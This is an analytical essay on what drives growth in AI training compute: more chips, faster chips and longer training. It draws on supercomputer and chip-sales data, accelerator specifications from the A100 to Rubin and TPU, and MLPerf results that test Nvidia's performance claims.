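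The researchers searched the web in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and had a language model extract the names of computer systems from more than 20,000 websites. They checked the roughly 2,500 resulting candidates by hand and added systems from other lists. To qualify, a system had to occupy a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that began operating between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked in the top ten at the time. Total performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5× a year, doubling about every nine months.

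The leading systems at the start and end of the period show the same even split. In January 2019, the leader was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. In March 2025, it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 57 times Summit's peak speed, because it had 7.2 times as many chips and each was 7.9 times as fast.

Growth between those dates was much less even. In June 2024, the leading system in the study was Meta's, which had 24,576 H100s. It had fewer chips than Summit but was seven times as fast, so growth in the study's record up to that point had come entirely from better chips. Nine months later, Colossus had eight times as many chips as Meta's system, and they were of nearly the same type.

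Part of that jump may reflect missing data. The study covers less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and Epoch AI's separate data on data centers include a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, that had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, more than three times that of Meta's system. Since then, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, compared with every nine months in the supercomputer study.

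### Why the two studies disagree

Government machines explain most of the disagreement. They were already large in 2019 and their performance grew by only 1.9× a year, compared with 2.7× for company systems. Nearly all the largest training runs take place on company systems, so these are the better comparison. Among them, chip count grew faster than performance per chip. If training time is left out of the training-run data, the two sources agree closely:

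| Data | More chips, per year | Faster chips, per year | Share from more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, time left out | 1.69× | 1.41× | 60% |
| Leading supercomputers, all owners | 1.60× | 1.60× | 50% |
| Leading supercomputers, companies only | 1.82× | 1.50× | 60% |
| Companies only, fastest precision | 1.83× | 1.65× | 55% |

The first three rows treat precision slightly differently, so the match at 60% is partly luck. The supercomputer figures in the middle rows use 16-bit speed throughout. The last row uses each chip's highest speed in 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. This makes chip improvement look more important because newer chips get credit for supporting lower precision, but it overstates the speed of early 8-bit chips, since few developers were training in 8-bit when those chips appeared.

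Training time accounts for the remaining difference. The combined performance of company systems grew 3.0× a year at the fastest precision. Pilz and colleagues multiply this by a 1.4× yearly increase in training time to get 4.2×, almost exactly the growth in training compute. Chip count accounts for 42% of that growth, chip speed for 35% and training time for 23%. In both approaches, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, and the main difference is how the rest is divided.

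Throughout the period, the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed, so developers could in principle have expanded their runs by using more of an existing system. The performance needed for the largest runs grew slightly faster than the performance of the largest systems, at 3.4× a year compared with 3.0×, but the difference was not statistically significant.

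The number of chips is also an imperfect measure of the investment behind this growth, because newer chips usually cost more. The hardware cost of leading systems rose 1.9× a year, from about $200 million for Summit to $7 billion for Colossus, while performance per dollar rose 1.36× a year. By this measure, higher spending accounts for about 68% of the growth in performance and better performance per dollar accounts for 32%. Most of the cost estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three.

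The split is similar for electricity. Each year, the power needed by the leading systems doubled and their performance per watt improved by 1.34×. Summit needed 13 megawatts, and Colossus needed about 300. Nearly all of the improvement in efficiency came from the chips, since cooling and power conversion were already fairly efficient.

Most of the money came from companies. Their share of the performance in the study rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, as AI supercomputers changed from scientific instruments into equipment for commercial products. The United States had about 75% of the performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. Traditional supercomputers, which governments mostly pay for, grew much more slowly. The performance of the fastest machine on the Top500 list, which ranks systems by 64-bit arithmetic, grew about 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023.

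### Growth in all the chips sold

The result changes again when the data include chips that are never used in a record training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply most of the world's AI computing power. By the database's first release in January 2026, their chips had as much computing power as more than 15 million H100s.

At that time, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×), doubling every seven months. In October 2026, it revised this to about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Companies rushed to buy the new H100 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared.

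The revision mostly separates two periods that the earlier estimate had combined. The January data already show the slower growth. Quarterly computing power rose from about 0.92 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6× a year. An older Epoch AI series for Nvidia alone shows total computing power growing 2.3× a year since 2019, so 2023 was probably the exception.

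Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The timing of Nvidia's products could also explain the apparent slowdown. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by the end of its July 2026 quarter, so the latest data come from a gap between chip generations.

Dividing computing power by the number of chips shows what drove each period. The first two rows below come from adding up the January data, and the third comes from a more recent Epoch AI estimate for Google's TPUs:

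| Chips and period | Computing power | Number of chips | Power per chip | Share from more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 5.8× | 2.7× | 2.2× | 56% |
| Five designers, Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 4.2× | 1.55× | 2.7× | 30% |
| Broadcom's TPUs, Q2 to Q3 2026 | 2.0× | 1.65× | 1.2× | 72% |

In 2023, Nvidia sold many more chips while replacing the A100 with the H100, which counts as about three A100s. The H100 and the similar H200 together rose from 19% to 91% of its unit sales. That year's increase in computing power was so large because both the number of chips and the average performance per chip were growing quickly.

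From early 2024 to late 2025, the number of chips rose by only about half, and better chips supplied 70% of the growth. Blackwell chips, which each count as about 2.5 H100s, went from none of Nvidia's sales to 86%. Google's chips improved even more. In early 2024 it was mostly receiving the TPU v5e, equivalent to a fifth of an H100, and by late 2025 it was mostly receiving the v6e, equivalent to nearly a whole one. Leaving out Amazon, whose figures are the least certain, gives the same 70%.

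But some of the gain per chip comes from counting more silicon as one chip. Nvidia builds each Blackwell chip from two large pieces of silicon in one package, while an H100 has one.

### One quarter of TPU shipments

Broadcom's TPU shipments grew in both number of chips and average computing power per chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

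Computing power doubled while the number of chips rose by 65%, so the average chip became 2/1.65, or about 1.21, times as powerful. On a logarithmic scale, more chips accounted for about 72% of the growth (ln 1.65 / ln 2 ≈ 0.50 / 0.69) and better chips for 28%.

The average TPU's computing power rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. Google's TPU v7 is worth about 2.3, which suggests that some of the chips shipped were newer, although rounding could also explain the difference. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i, in its fiscal third quarter. That fits the figures but does not show how many of the 800,000 chips were TPU 8i.

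The contrast with 2024–25 shows that short periods can be misleading. Chips improve in jumps when a new generation arrives, while factories can increase output between generations. Better chips will therefore account for most of the growth in a period that includes a major changeover, and volume will account for most of it between changeovers. The rates for training runs and supercomputers are less affected by this because they cover several generations.

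The largest training runs have grown faster than the chip supply. More and faster chips increased the computing power used in those runs by about 2.4× a year, close to the current growth in worldwide sales, and longer training supplied the rest of the growth. Epoch AI finds that rapid growth in revenue and funding has also let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole, giving them a larger share of the supply.

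### What developers do not disclose

Estimates of the split for training runs rely on the minority of developers who publish details. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, about half the entries do not name the manufacturer of the chips. When Pilz and colleagues tried to match the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025 to systems in their data, they found a plausible match for about half and official confirmation for a third. They found no match for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

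Developers missing from the dataset may have made different choices from the ones who publish. Meta and xAI have announced large clusters of Nvidia chips, while Google rarely publicizes its TPU clusters. A company that designs its own chips could use a larger number of cheaper, slower ones, and little of this would show up in the data. The bootstrap cannot correct for this because it only resamples models already in the dataset. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the percentile ranges.

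The supercomputer study has the same weakness. It covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including 43% of Meta's H100s but none of Apple's. It also counts each campus separately, although Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several sites and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. If more developers now do this, the size of the largest single system becomes a less reliable guide to how many chips a training run uses.

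Sales data avoid some of these problems because chip companies have to report revenue. But the data record deliveries, and customers may take months to install the chips. Some quarterly figures are also smoothed. The database lists exactly 125,000 Trainium2 chips for every quarter of 2024 because Epoch AI had only a rough total for the year and spread it evenly. Sales data also cannot show how many of the chips a laboratory used for training.

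The gap matters most for recent models. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings in 2026. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but without chip counts and training times there is no direct way to check this or to tell which factor has grown most since Grok 4. Reinforcement learning complicates the count even when a developer discloses the details. Reflection's Beam, for example, has one chip count and training time for pretraining and another for reinforcement learning, and there is no obvious way to include both in a single trend line.

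## What makes each generation of chips and clusters faster?

Nvidia's Rubin chip, which went into production in 2026, multiplies 16-bit numbers about 13 times as fast as the company's 2020 chip, the A100. Most of that gain came from putting more transistors in each package and using more electricity to run them. Rubin is 112 times as fast if each chip trains at the lowest floating-point precision it supports, which is 4 bits for Rubin and 16 bits for the A100.

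The speeds below are in trillions of FLOP/s, without sparsity.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | Speed at lowest precision | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 312 (16-bit) | 2.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 (2024) | 2,500 | 10,000 (4-bit) | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
| B300 (2025) | 2,500 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
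| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 22 TB/s | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Google TPU v7, Ironwood (2025) | 2,307 | 4,614 (8-bit) | 7.4 TB/s | about 1,000 W |

The A100 and H100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheets. Nvidia lists the H100's speeds with sparsity, so the table halves them. The B200 row describes the version in 72-chip racks. Nvidia's Blackwell data sheet also lists a version for eight-chip servers that is 10% slower and draws up to 1,000 watts. For the B300, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood gives 2,500 teraflops, which matches Nvidia's published total for a full rack. Reflection assumed 2,250 teraflops for the GB300s that trained Beam. At 2,500, its best utilization would have been about 19% instead of 21%.

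Rubin's power draw is uncertain. Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per chip for some comparisons in its June 2026 data sheet. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* describes a 500-watt increase, to 2,300 watts, and a chart in MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) also uses 2,300. Nvidia's product page for Rubin lists a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s instead of 22.

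Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the chip's speeds but not its power use. Analysts at XPU.pub infer the power use from Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts. Amazon's Trainium2 runs at about 1,300 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, two-thirds of the H100's speed.

### More transistors in each package

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a circuit that multiplies two numbers needs hundreds or thousands of them. Smaller transistors let a designer fit more of these circuits on the same piece of silicon, and each operation uses less energy.

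The machines that print a chip's circuits can expose only about 8.6 square centimeters at a time, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon, or die. The H100's one die is close to that limit and has 80 billion transistors. Blackwell gets around the limit by joining two dies with a 10 TB/s link, which is fast enough for software to treat them as one chip. Together they have 208 billion transistors, according to a comparison by Nvidia. That is 2.6 times as many as the H100, and the B200's 16-bit speed is 2.5 times as high. Each die has only 30% more transistors than the H100's, so the second die accounts for about three-quarters of the increase.

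Rubin also has two dies, but with 336 billion transistors in total (Nvidia, 2026). That is 1.6 times as many as the B200, an increase that came from greater density. Its 16-bit speed is also 1.6 times the B200's, so since the H100, 16-bit speed has grown almost exactly in line with the number of transistors.

Designers can also make a chip faster at some calculations by reassigning transistors from others. The B300 has as many transistors as the B200 but is 1.5 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. It is much slower with the 64-bit numbers used in scientific simulation, at 1.3 trillion FLOP/s compared with 40 trillion for the B200, and its speed with 8-bit integers is lower by a factor of 30.

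### Circuits that multiply whole matrices

An ordinary processor core fetches two numbers, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total and starts again. It spends much of its time and energy fetching numbers and issuing instructions. A matrix circuit loads two small blocks of numbers and computes all their products together. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks takes 64 multiplications, which would require 128 reads if the inputs were fetched separately for each one. The matrix circuit needs only 32 reads, one for each number in the two blocks.

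Nvidia introduced its matrix circuits, called Tensor Cores, in the V100 in 2017. According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic with Tensor Cores and 78 trillion without them. The switch to matrix circuits gives a one-time gain. Since making it, Nvidia and Google have gained speed by making the circuits bigger and having them multiply numbers with fewer bits.

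Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. Nvidia explains that Rubin's Tensor Cores handle twice as many of these products per clock cycle as Blackwell's. Rubin also has 224 processing units, compared with 160 in the B300, a Blackwell chip. Together, these two changes would make Rubin 2.8 times as fast as the B300, but its 8-bit speed is 3.5 times as high. A faster clock probably accounts for most of the remaining factor of 1.25. The doubling evidently does not apply to 16-bit numbers, since Rubin's 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times the B300's.

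Google's chips have also become faster by doing more operations per clock cycle. XPU.pub infers that Ironwood does 16 times as many 8-bit operations per cycle as the earlier TPU v5p, but runs at 1.1 GHz instead of 1.75 GHz, for a tenfold speedup overall. With 16-bit numbers the speedup is fivefold, because the v5p, unlike Ironwood, is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

### Lower precision

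Halving the length of numbers lets twice as many fit in the same memory and move through the same wiring on the chip. The circuit that multiplies them shrinks even more, because it combines every significant bit of one number with every significant bit of the other. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has eight significant bits, so each multiplication combines 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of bits. The usual 8-bit format has four significant bits and needs 16 pairs, and the 4-bit format has two and needs 4. The rest of each number stores its sign and its exponent, which sets its scale.

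The table compares the gain from each upgrade with and without the change in precision. The last column uses a logarithmic scale.

| Upgrade | Gain at each chip's lowest precision | Gain at 16 bits | Part of the gain that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 6.3× | 3.2× | 38% |
| H100 to B200 | 5.1× | 2.5× | 43% |
| B200 to B300 | 1.5× | 1.0× | all |
| B300 to Rubin | 2.3× | 1.6× | 45% |
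| A100 to Rubin | 112× | 12.8× | 46% |

The part of the speedup that disappears when precision is held fixed is still a gain for developers who can train at the lower precision. Its size depends on which precision is held fixed. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers on both chips gets 3.5 times the peak speed by moving from a B200 to a Rubin. Going from 16 to 8 bits raises peak speed 4.4-fold on Rubin, compared with twofold on earlier chips, because Nvidia concentrated the improvements on lower-precision formats.

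The advantage of Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, also shrinks when speeds are compared at the same precision. It can do 12,600 trillion 4-bit FLOP/s, 2.7 times Ironwood's 8-bit speed. Google Cloud attributes a doubling to the 4-bit format itself, which implies a gain of only about 1.4× at 8 bits. Its memory is also slightly slower than Ironwood's, apparently to lower costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

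### More power

A chip's power depends on how much circuitry switches, how often, and at what voltage:

**power ≈ switched capacitance × voltage² × clock speed**

Capacitance here measures the electric charge needed to switch the circuits, and it grows with the number of active transistors. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage too. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, power grows with the cube of clock speed, so a 10% faster clock takes about 33% more power. Many slow multipliers are therefore more efficient than a few fast ones, which helps explain why Google was willing to lower Ironwood's clock speed.

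For decades, each reduction in transistor size allowed a lower voltage, so chips could become denser without running hotter. This approach stopped working well in the mid-2000s. Nvidia's flagship chip used 300 watts in 2016, and Rubin uses 2,300 watts, according to MUFG. From the A100 to Rubin, power rose 4.5- to 5.8-fold while 16-bit speed rose 12.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in power is 60–70% as large as the increase in speed.

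Heat then becomes a design problem for the whole building. At 2,300 watts each, the 72 accelerators in a Rubin rack would give off about 166 kilowatts of heat. Air can't carry that much away from such a small space, so Nvidia cools these racks with liquid.

### Why fast arithmetic sits idle

A processor can't multiply numbers until they arrive from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor, in vertical stacks of memory chips connected by very wide sets of wires. The first version of the A100 could read 1.56 TB/s, up from 0.9 TB/s for the V100, according to a US government computing center (ALCF, 2021). Rubin reaches 22 TB/s, partly because its new HBM4 memory has a connection twice as wide as that of the previous type.

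Dividing a chip's speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte to stay fully busy. At 16-bit precision this is about 150 for the A100, 295 for the H100, 313 for the B200 and 182 for Rubin. Rubin's figure is lower than the B200's because its memory bandwidth improved more than its 16-bit speed. At 8-bit precision, however, the requirement rose from 625 on the B200 to about 800 on Rubin.

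Whether a job meets the requirement depends on how often it reuses each number. Suppose a layer of a model multiplies a matrix of n × n parameters by the data for b tokens. This takes 2bn² FLOP. The chip reads n² parameters and bn inputs and writes bn outputs, at two bytes each. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives:

**FLOP per byte = bn / (n + 2b)**

With n = 16,384 and a single token, the ratio is about 1. An H100 would then reach only about 0.3% of its peak speed because it would spend nearly all its time waiting for parameters. About 300 tokens would be just enough to keep it busy. With 8,192 tokens, the ratio is 4,096 and arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

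Pretraining processes thousands of tokens at a time, so memory speed rarely limits its large matrix multiplications. Generating text is much harder to speed up because a model produces one token at a time for each user. An operator can serve many users together so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, but the chip must still read each conversation's stored context separately. Reinforcement learning generates a lot of text, so it leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

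Pretraining still runs far below peak speed, partly because some operations do little arithmetic on each number. One example is softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into proportions. It requires exponentials, which special circuits compute. From Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell, Nvidia made matrix operations 2.5 times as fast but raised the rate of exponentials only from 4.5 to 5 trillion per second. The B300 raised that rate to 10.7 trillion.

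A step that doesn't get faster takes up a growing share of the time. If matrix multiplication takes 80% of the time on an H100 and becomes 2.5 times as fast, the remaining 20% stays the same and the whole job becomes only 1.9 times as fast:

**1 / (0.20 + 0.80/2.5) = 1.92**

### Splitting a model across chips

Large models don't fit on one accelerator. Training software typically stores about 16 bytes per parameter. Four are for a 16-bit parameter and its gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change), and twelve are for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. For the 405 billion parameters of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, this comes to 6.5 terabytes. Storing it would take 81 H100s or 23 Rubins, without counting the space needed for intermediate results.

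Developers combine several ways of dividing training among chips. In tensor parallelism, the chips split each matrix, so they must exchange partial results several times in every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a different set of layers and passes its output to the next group. In data parallelism, complete copies of the model process different text and average their gradients, so every copy makes the same update.

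Meta's 2024 run remains a good example because the company described it in detail. Meta split each layer across the eight H100s in a server and split the layers across 16 servers, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. It ran 128 copies, for a total of 16,384 chips.

Pipelines waste time because the last group has nothing to do until the first data arrive, and the first group finishes early. In the simplest schedule, with p groups and m batches of data passing through, the idle share is:

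**(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)**

With 16 groups, chips are idle 32% of the time if there are 32 batches and 48% if there are 16. When Meta doubled its cluster, each copy of the model went from 32 sequences per training step to 16. But Meta used a better schedule that gave each chip several smaller sets of layers, and speed per chip fell by only 7%.

Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic between chips. Developers usually place the experts, the parts of the model that activate only for some tokens, on different chips. The data for each token must travel to its experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) points out that this takes enormous bandwidth.

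### Faster links

Nvidia's NVLink connects accelerators within a server or rack. Its bandwidth per chip, counting both directions, rose from 300 GB/s on the V100 to 600 on the A100, 900 on the H100, 1,800 on Blackwell and 3,600 on Rubin. From the A100 to Rubin, this bandwidth grew 6-fold, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic grew 13-fold.

The number of chips on these links has also grown. NVLink typically joined eight H100s in one server, but it joins 72 Blackwell or Rubin chips in a rack. Developers can therefore divide a layer, or a set of experts, among more chips without sending data outside the rack. The network outside is still much slower. An H100 with a 400-gigabit network connection has about nine times as much bandwidth over NVLink as over the network, and the ratio for a Rubin rack is almost the same.

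A rough calculation for Llama 3 shows why slow links matter more in large clusters. Each copy of the model was spread across 128 chips. At two bytes each, the gradients for one copy take up 810 GB, or 6.3 GB per chip. To average gradients across copies by the usual method, each chip sends about twice that, which takes 0.25 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. A training step covered about 16 million tokens and took roughly 6 seconds, so the exchange would add about 4% if the chips did nothing else meanwhile. With twice as many copies and the same amount of text per step, the arithmetic would take half as long but the exchange would take about the same time, so it would add 8%. In practice, the added time is smaller because chips send some gradients while still computing others.

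### Failures

Failures also become more common as a cluster grows. Most training software synchronizes all the chips, so one faulty accelerator can stop the whole run. Meta traced nearly four-fifths of the unplanned interruptions in its run to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Including planned stops, the run was interrupted once for every 5.2 years of single-chip operation. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every 27 minutes.

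Developers limit the damage by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state. Frequent saving takes time, but infrequent saving means repeating more work after a failure. If a save takes c minutes and failures are M minutes apart on average, the best interval between saves is about √(2cM) minutes, and the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is about:

**√(2c / M)**

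With one-minute saves, the loss would be about 11% at Meta's failure rate and 27% with 100,000 chips. Restart time would add to this loss. If each restart took an hour, as Reflection's typically did, a 100,000-chip cluster with Meta's failure rate would make almost no progress. Operators of very large clusters need more reliable parts, much quicker restarts, and software that can continue without a failed group of chips.

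Nvidia has tried to reduce maintenance downtime with Rubin. The company told the Hot Chips conference that health checks on earlier chips took a server offline for hours, while Rubin can run them during normal work, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Technicians can also replace the switches that connect the chips while the rack keeps running.

Running thousands of chips in step also causes electrical problems, because power use swings up and down as they all calculate and then all pause to exchange data. Energy storage in the Rubin rack absorbs some of these swings, and Nvidia reports that it lowers peak power during language-model training by 13%.

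### Long-run trends in speed and efficiency

The performance of leading accelerators has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI, whose hardware database covers more than 180 accelerators. From the A100 to Rubin, performance grew 1.53× a year at 16 bits, which fits this trend fairly well, and 2.2× a year at each chip's lowest precision.

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly, and its rate is less clear. Epoch AI puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to only 29%. Other evidence favors the lower figure:

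- The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier, an improvement of about 32% a year.
- Nvidia's flagship chips went from 300 to 2,300 watts in ten years, or 23% more power each year. If speed grew 1.6-fold a year, efficiency must have grown by about 30%.
- In the supercomputer study by Pilz and colleagues, performance per watt improved by 34% a year.

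Energy efficiency has nearly stopped improving at 16-bit precision. The H100 does 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt and the B200 does 2.1 trillion, but the B300 drops to 1.8 trillion, and Rubin does between 1.7 and 2.2 trillion, depending on which power figure is right. At 8-bit precision, though, Rubin is about twice as efficient as the B200. Google's TPU 8t also has about twice the performance per watt of Ironwood, according to ServeTheHome (2026), but some of that gain must come from its 4-bit format.

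Data centers also need power for equipment other than chips. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data center has 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip for everything in the building. The design relies on power management that can increase the number of chips by up to 40%. Without a 40% increase, the same building would hold about 28,600 chips, or 3,500 watts of the building's power per chip.

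### Why lower precision has little more to give

Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings, each of which roughly doubles speed. Only two more are possible even in theory, to 2 bits and then 1. Epoch AI concludes that developers have already captured most of the easy gains and have little or no room to go lower.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. The usual 4-bit format has the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative. A value of 5 must be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20%. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, reduces such errors by dividing the numbers into blocks of 16 and giving each block an 8-bit scaling factor suited to the size of its numbers. A further 32-bit factor applies to the whole matrix.

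With an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, a 4-bit format uses (16 × 4 + 8)/16 = 4.5 bits per number. This reduces memory use by a factor of 1.8 compared with 8 bits per number, rather than 2. A 2-bit format with the same scaling would need 2.5 bits per number, and each number in a block could take only four values.

Training needs more precision than inference because it works by accumulating small changes. BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 leaves it unchanged. A thousand such updates should double the parameter but would have no effect. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy of each parameter and use lower-precision numbers mainly as inputs to matrix multiplication. When rounding gradients to 4 bits, software can also round up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the errors cancel out on average.

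The best-known test suggests that 4-bit training works, at least for a mid-sized model. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 4-bit numbers for most of the matrix multiplication. The model scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, the same as a version trained with 8-bit numbers, but did slightly worse on coding. The researchers had to keep roughly 15% of the main matrix layers at 16-bit precision. By the 6ND rule, the run used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Grok 4's training compute, so it doesn't show whether small errors would build up in a much larger run.

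The work that stays at higher precision also limits the gain in speed. If 70% of a run's time went to 8-bit multiplication, and switching to 4 bits doubled the speed of that part, the whole run would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

Nvidia is also seeking gains from sparsity, where the chip drops the two values closest to zero in every group of four and skips their multiplications. It advertises Rubin at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for inference, compared with 35,000 trillion for training, because the inference figure includes sparsity. In Nvidia's tests, accuracy was close to that of ordinary calculation, and the company says most models need no retraining to use sparsity.

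## Are new accelerators really ten times faster?

New accelerators are not ten times faster at training. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, the industry's standard speed tests, Nvidia's Rubin chips trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the same number of the company's previous chips. Gains of ten times or more appear in inference, mostly when a service has to answer each user quickly, and vendors usually advertise these larger gains.

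### What Nvidia claims for Rubin

Nvidia's product page for the 72-chip Rubin rack compares it with GB200 racks, which contain B200 chips. In August 2026, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* made larger claims in a comparison with the newer GB300 racks, which contain B300 chips.

| Claim for Rubin | Baseline | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth the cost per token, and up to 10× the tokens per megawatt | GB200 | Kimi-K2-Thinking model, about 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out | Nvidia figures, "subject to change" |
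| One-quarter of the chips for training | GB200 | Mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month | Projection |
| Up to 30× the tokens per megawatt | GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro model, recorded coding sessions | Measured by Nvidia |
| Up to 35× lower cost per token | GB300 | Same workload | Measured by Nvidia |

The August figures come from AgentX, a test designed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, including the pauses while the agent uses its tools, so every system receives the same traffic. Nvidia says in a technical post that the 30× gain applies when each user receives 160 tokens a second. Nvidia ran the test itself, and SemiAnalysis had not reviewed the results when Nvidia published them.

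The 30× and 35× figures can both be right. If they describe the same operating point, a megawatt of Rubins must cost about 14% less to own and run than a megawatt of GB300s (30/35 ≈ 0.86). This is possible because each Rubin draws more power, so a megawatt supports fewer chips. The product page's other 35× figure is unrelated. It is the projected throughput per megawatt when Rubin racks work alongside racks of another chip, the Groq 3 LPX.

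Only the claim that Rubin needs a quarter as many chips concerns training, and it is fairly close to what the data sheets imply. Rubin's peak speed is 3.5 times the B200's at both 4-bit and 8-bit precision, so doing the same job with a quarter of the chips would also require about 14% higher utilization. Rubin's better memory and links could make that possible for such a large model, but nobody has published a training run of that size to test it.

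### What the training tests found

The industry consortium MLCommons runs the MLPerf benchmarks. The MLPerf training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. A company can use low-precision arithmetic to train faster, but the result counts only if the model still reaches the target.

In the November 2025 round, v5.1, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B on 2,560 Blackwell chips in 18.79 minutes, 3 times as fast as its earlier result with the same number of Hopper chips. Nvidia said Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation, was more than 4 times as fast as Hopper. Hopper's H100 came out in 2022 and the B300 in 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 1.6× a year, the same as Epoch AI's long-run trend for leading accelerators.

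Part of the gain came from lower precision and newer software. Nvidia was the only company to submit results using 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips don't support. It kept the last few training steps at 8 bits to protect accuracy. On the data sheets, the B200's peak speed is 5.1 times the H100's when each chip runs at its lowest precision, well above the threefold gain in training.

Rubin first appeared in the November 2026 round, v6.1. Nvidia (2026) compared it with the GB300 on all seven tests:

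| Test | What the system trains | Chips | Rubin's gain per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Mixture-of-experts language model | 1,024 | 2× |
| gpt-oss 20B | Small mixture-of-experts language model | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small dense language model | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | A small set of added parameters in an existing model | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5× |
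| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Language model, by reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation system | 128 | 1.4× |

On DeepSeek-V3, Rubin took 4.14 minutes and the GB300 took 8.03, a gain of 1.94× before rounding. Nvidia gives the MLCommons entry number for every result in the comparison, so the underlying times are public. But performance per chip is not an official MLPerf measure, and Nvidia chose which entries to compare and calculated the ratios itself.

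Every gain is below the 2.3× increase in peak 4-bit speed from the B300 to Rubin, and the median gain is 1.5×. Rubin's maximum power is 1.3 to 1.6 times the B300's, depending on which figure is right. If both chips ran at maximum power, training per watt would change by between −9% and +17% on the median test and rise by 18–51% on DeepSeek-V3. These are rough estimates because the training results do not include measured power.

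The results also help assess Nvidia's projection that Rubin would need one-quarter as many chips as the older GB200. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* that GB300 systems trained up to 60% faster than GB200 systems in the June 2026 round, v6.0. Multiplying that by Rubin's best result against the GB300 gives Rubin an advantage of about 3.2× over the GB200. This figure is probably too high for most jobs because it combines maximums from two different rounds, so Nvidia's 4× looks optimistic, but not wildly so.

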